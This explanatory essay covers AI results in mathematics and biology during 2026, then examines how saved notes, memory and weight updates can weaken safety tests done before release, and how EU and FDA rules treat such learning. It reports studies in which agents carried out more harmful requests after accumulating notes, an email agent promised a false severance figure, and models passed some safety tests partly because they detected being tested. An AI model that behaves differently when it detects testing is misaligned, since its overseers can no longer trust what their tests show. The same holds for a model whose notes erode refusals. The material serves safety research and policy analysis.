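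People contributed a good deal to Alpöge's proof. He describes months of work with Claude and credits it with a suggestion about the length of a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of mathematical function into another. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. No one can yet say whether any new concept would belong to him or to Claude.

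As of December 2026, formal checking was well ahead of understanding.

| Result | Correctness | Do people understand the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (OpenAI, May) | Formalised in Lean | Well enough to improve and adapt it |
| Zeta strip (OpenAI, October) | Formalised in Lean, and others have repeated the check | Partly; mathematicians have discussed its method |
| Hodge special case (OpenAI, October) | Not yet verified | Possibly nobody does |
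| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI, October) | Lean code checked against the problem by five physicists | The five physicists don't claim to, fully |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Verified in Lean by several checkers | Not yet |

Only about 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. She found much of the model's proof of it unclear.

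### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies choose which of their own successes to report, so the research group Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose important and difficult Erdős problems before any model attempted them. He picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report testing five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing, to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

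This set-up gives much better answers to two of the four questions than OpenAI's own releases do. It did not update the model's weights, so the model could keep what it worked out only in its context or in saved notes. No person guided the model, but it could write and run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and use the Lean checker to find out whether a proof was complete. Erdős and other mathematicians had posed the problems.

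Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a total of five problems solved for over $220,000 of computing, and calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That count includes work from outside Epoch, so it isn't comparable with the first score of two.

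One of the five solutions is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points, provided $k \le n$. For trees with four points in a graph of nine, the limit is 9 edges. Three separate triangles have 9 edges and contain no such tree, so the limit can't be lower.

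Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. List the points in every possible order, and each time count the edges at the first point. Each point comes first in $(n-1)!$ of the orders, and each of the $m$ edges has two ends, so the total is $2m(n-1)!$. For any tree $T$ with $k$ points, a step-by-step argument shows that this total is at most

$$C(T)+(k-2)\,n!,$$

where $C(T)$ counts only the cases in which the points listed up to the far end of the edge contain a copy of $T$ rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T)=0$, so

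$$2m(n-1)!\le(k-2)\,n!\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m\le\frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

Any graph with more edges must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting in two ways is a standard technique, and the definition of $C(T)$ uses only orders, edges and trees. The difficulty was choosing what to count. Someone could call $C(T)$ a new notion, but a modest one unless it helps with other problems.

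Another solution concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One such set is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by constructing a sequence of matrices that give sets whose largest number is an ever smaller fraction of $2^n$. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in space, and found this more natural. If other mathematicians adopt his version, they may learn a concept from it that Bloom, rather than Astra, brought to the proof.

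### An enzyme system that others had studied

In biology it is often harder to tell who had an idea first. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from its new biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to study further. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

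The enzyme was already known from earlier studies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic credited Claude with recognising the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen then disputed even that credit, saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work.

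One user's conversation doesn't enter another's context, but the team's ideas could have reached Anthropic's agents through training data, through some shared store, or by becoming public in another way. Two groups that study the same sequences may also find the same repeats independently. This is more plausible because a Stanford team described a comparable but distinct system at about the same time. We can't tell from the match alone which explanation is right. If the agents did work out the idea independently, it was new to them in Boden's sense, though not new in history.

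Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction and that the agents chose which leads to pursue. People carried out all the laboratory experiments, and the group that ran the project also trains Claude in biology, so that training may have prepared the model well for this kind of search. The search is impressive, since an expert might have needed weeks or months to do it. But the agents recognised an unfamiliar example of a pattern that biologists already knew from CRISPR, which is closer to applying an existing concept than to forming a new one.

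The system's function is still unknown, so biologists have little to reuse yet. Early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them. If biologists work out what the system does and find a new kind of mechanism, they may well gain a new concept, but they will have done much of the work themselves.

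### How much of discovery is rearrangement?

Experts who have traced AI proofs to their sources often find familiar ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had found a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether such a group exists. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he and his colleagues found that the main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes this as patiently assembling puzzle pieces rather than making a profound intellectual leap. In the same article, the mathematician Steven Miller says that another of the August proofs, about packing spheres, depends on an argument from his 2016 paper that was presented as original.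 OpenAI said it would make small updates to the manuscript.

Henry Yuen reached a milder version of the same view. Another August result improved on his 2016 theorem, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he writes that its proof starts where his paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively know. Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

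Human proofs are similar. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, even when the arrangement is new. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the sofic result, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By this standard, a connection can be as great an achievement as a new theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, adds that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

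None of these AI results has clearly introduced a concept that reorganises a whole subject, as people sometimes do with notions such as the group or the matrix. An AI proof that rearranges existing ideas can still be valuable, and it would be unfair to dismiss it for that if most good work by people does the same.

Solving an open problem is weak evidence of a new concept because problems stay open for many reasons. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Suppose that 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were of this kind and the rest needed a new concept. A system that could only combine known ideas would solve 360 problems if it succeeded on nine in ten of those 400. That is close to the 372 on which OpenAI reported progress, so we can't tell from the number of successes whether the model also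 formed new concepts. These models were also trained on a great deal of modern mathematics, unlike talkie, which was trained on almost nothing written after 1930. It is therefore hard to rule out that an unfamiliar idea came from an obscure paper.

The absence of a new theory is also weak evidence, because nobody asked these models for one. Epoch's test counted only proofs of statements that people had already written down, and Epoch acknowledges that it doesn't measure the ability to find problems. Epoch cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Astra's 66 failures in the main test may also partly reflect the labour of writing proofs in Lean. The unit-distance disproof, for example, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines of code. A useful new concept may also already be in the 17 million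 lines of the Riemann proof. Évariste Galois's papers were far shorter, and mathematicians still took decades to recognise the importance of the groups he introduced around 1830.

The Yang–Mills problem, which comes from the mathematics of particle physics, may offer a better test. In October OpenAI announced a proof of its first part, that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The other part, the mass gap, is to show that the theory allows no massless particles. Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that this part has no comparable earlier work, and he guesses that a solution is far off. If a model solved it, hard work on an existing programme would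 be a much less likely explanation, though people would still have to understand the proof to find out what the explanation was.

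## What does the answer change for testing and regulation?

Developers and regulators rely heavily on tests done before release to decide whether a system is safe to use. Such a test runs one set of weights on a sample of contexts and records how often the system does something harmful. The result applies to later use only if the weights stay the same and the later contexts resemble the sample.

Whether a context can give a model new concepts matters less for testing in practice than it seems. If prompts can only select among abilities that a model acquired in training, testers could in principle find every dangerous ability by trying enough prompts, whereas the effects of a concept learned from context may depend on material that nobody has written yet. In either case, testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$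 texts of 100 tokens. The failures that researchers have measured in adapting systems also mostly involve familiar ideas.

### Learning within a conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety requests, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. Reading alone had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after reading long texts that took the opposing side.

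The models' actions changed too. When GPT-5 chose tools for a task, and each choice implied a position, 40.6% of its choices changed after the debate. In a related experiment on persuasion, stated answers shifted in the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A tester who stopped after two rounds would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Geng and colleagues picked safety requests on which the models already disagreed. But random variation can't explain all of the changes, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing web research. A model can change its answer about gun control without forming a new concept. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, so testers can deal with this problem by sampling much longer conversations.

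### Notes that accumulate

Longer test conversations won't help if a system saves notes after its release, because the notes don't exist when the tests take place. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how such notes affect safety. They first recorded how often web-browsing agents carried out harmful requests. The agents then did ordinary, harmless web tasks and saved notes on how to do them. The researchers repeated the safety test with the same weights, but this time the software added the three most relevant notes to the prompt at each step.

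| Model | Harmful requests carried out, without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

If a company released an agent only when it carried out fewer than 20% of these requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass before release and fail after some routine work. The last column shows that a longer prompt isn't the cause. A five-point rise in one model is small, but in a version of the experiment with notes prepared in advance, the rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three safety tests.

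Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had gone from safe to unsafe. Most of the notes that caused this gave general steps for finishing a task, or steps that were harmless where the agent learned them but risky elsewhere, such as lighting something in a house. The notes recorded how to act but not when to refuse. In a minority of cases, they only helped the agent format its answer correctly, so the agent had probably looked safe earlier because it was incompetent. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

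The change can be much larger. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent complied with 0.6% of harmful requests at first and 20.6% once it had notes from earlier work. A test run before it had those notes would have missed the increase.

Monitoring a system after release is hard because its work can change along with the system. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the months before it collapsed. Unsafe answers accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, and the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new, and compared its answers with those of an agent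 that had no memory.

In simulated office work, memory systems that searched widely through old material eventually caused unsafe answers to 30% to 50% of requests. A system that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are high because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, but the upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests.

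In one case, an agent read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It saved a summary giving this range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a new and false figure that it had produced by recombining what it knew.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the failures in a simulated medical office, though its overall score implies that nearly half of its warnings were false alarms.

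### Weights that change

Once a system's weights change, an earlier test result describes a model that is no longer in use. A developer who sends the same update to everyone can test each new version, but comparing it only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at each update. After 50 updates, or about 17 days at three updates a day, it retains $0.99^{50}\approx0.605$ of its original compliance, a loss of about 40%. The example is hypothetical, and real updates may also improve safety, but it is a good reason to compare every version with the first one released.

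Personal adapters are harder to test because each user has a slightly different model. Systems that train on one puzzle and then discard the changes are easier to test, since testers can run the whole procedure, including the training, as often as they like.

A system can also behave differently because another system has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives estimates unlike those used to test it and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

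### What interpretability tools might miss

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of danger that its answers don't show. One tool is a dictionary of features, which is a list of directions in the model's internal values, each associated with a recognisable concept. Researchers fit the dictionary to values recorded from past text, then describe new values $h$ as a sum of a few entries:

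$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for entry $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength.

A concept formed in context may have no dictionary entry, because nothing like it occurred in the recorded text. Suppose the entries for "sword" and "sport" are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and that reading the rules of competitive screeging produces the values $(0.6,0.6,0.5)$. The dictionary represents these values as 0.6 of "sword" plus 0.6 of "sport" and leaves $(0,0,0.5)$ as error, so a researcher who ignores the error sees only two familiar concepts.

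Sometimes a model has only a blend of old concepts. On the four-word ring, for example, neighbour mixing turned A into an exact blend of A, B and D, which leaves no error. Researchers therefore can't tell from the list of entries alone whether a model has a new concept or a blend of old ones. They would have to check whether the error grows as the model reads, and whether altering the part of the values left over as error changes the model's answers. It is an open question how often dictionaries hide a new concept in practice.

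Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's vocabulary instead. For each token, they calculate how a small change in the internal values at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per token at each layer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, their method detected "halfway", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed all these representations, the model stayed fluent but became much worse at complex reasoning. This is good evidence that the model reasons with concepts it hasn't written down, at least when a single word names the concept.

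"Screeg" isn't a single token, so it has no direction of its own, and the method might show "sword" and "swing" instead. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe extensions for longer words and phrases, but a concept that nobody has named would still be missing from the list. Averaging over ordinary text also favours what a representation usually leads a model to output, but a concept formed in context may matter only in that context.

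There is also no unique way to split the values into words, because the vocabulary has more tokens than each layer has dimensions. For example, given the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the values $(2,1)$ could be two of the first plus one of the second, or one of the first plus one of the third. An odd cluster of words is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof of a new concept. Failing to find a suitable word isn't evidence that the concept is absent, since most of the model's features are outside the set this method finds.

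The method did expose a different weakness of pre-release tests. A model may pass partly because it detects that it is being tested. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the model's internal representations, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before.

### How the law treats learning after release

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system's behaviour change during use. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat adaptiveness as optional because of the word "may", and also treat learning patterns beyond those in the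 training data as optional. So the Act can apply to a chatbot whether or not it forms new concepts.

The stricter rules concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). For example, a recruitment tool that favours men might lead managers to interview more men, and then learn from the records of those interviews.

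A high-risk system also needs a new official assessment after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt, according to myctrl.tools' copy of *Article 43.4*. Learning here means "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The duties for the first group were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm.

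The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting each one separately. According to the National Law Review, plans can cover changes that software makes automatically. These changes can differ between hospitals or even patients, according to Healthcare Dive. But each planned change should be specific, and the manufacturer should be able to verify it.

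The dispute about new concepts matters for regulation because both the EU exception and the FDA plans require developers to describe changes in advance. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a program on images from a new scanner and specify the accuracy it must reach, but it can't describe a concept that the program hasn't formed yet. If systems form new concepts in use, a plan can only limit the effects of those concepts, for instance by setting a maximum error rate on a fixed test.

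### Should notes and long contexts count as learning?

The EU provisions do not explicitly mention saved notes or long contexts. Recital 128 is worded broadly enough to support including notes, since a note on how to complete a web task changes how a system carries out its functions. The Act also regulates whole systems, and a product's memory is part of the system. The description of feedback loops in Article 15(4) fits notes almost literally, because the system's output becomes its later input. If only weight changes counted, a developer could avoid the rule by storing the same lessons as text.

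On the other side, the Commission's guidelines describe an adapted system as one that may give different results for the same inputs. A developer could argue that adding a note to a prompt makes it a different input. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete than weights, and reassessing a system whenever it saved a user's preference for short answers would be excessive. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no initial assessment to compare later behaviour with. It also warns that a low threshold for high-risk use could impose a developer's duties on many companies that only use such systems. Its series of reports received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

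The case for covering persistent notes in high-risk systems seems stronger than for covering a single long conversation, because harmless notes changed the agents' behaviour a lot. If notes were covered, developers could use the exception for planned changes, so they wouldn't necessarily need a new assessment for every note. A long conversation's effects usually end with it, and testers can include long conversations in their samples before release.

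A developer testing a medical-office assistant could use the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. After every 200 interactions, the developer would give the same requests to a copy of the assistant with its current memory and a copy without memory, then compare the answers. If unsafe answers exceeded an agreed rate, the developer would restore an earlier version. This would work whether or not the assistant had formed a new concept.
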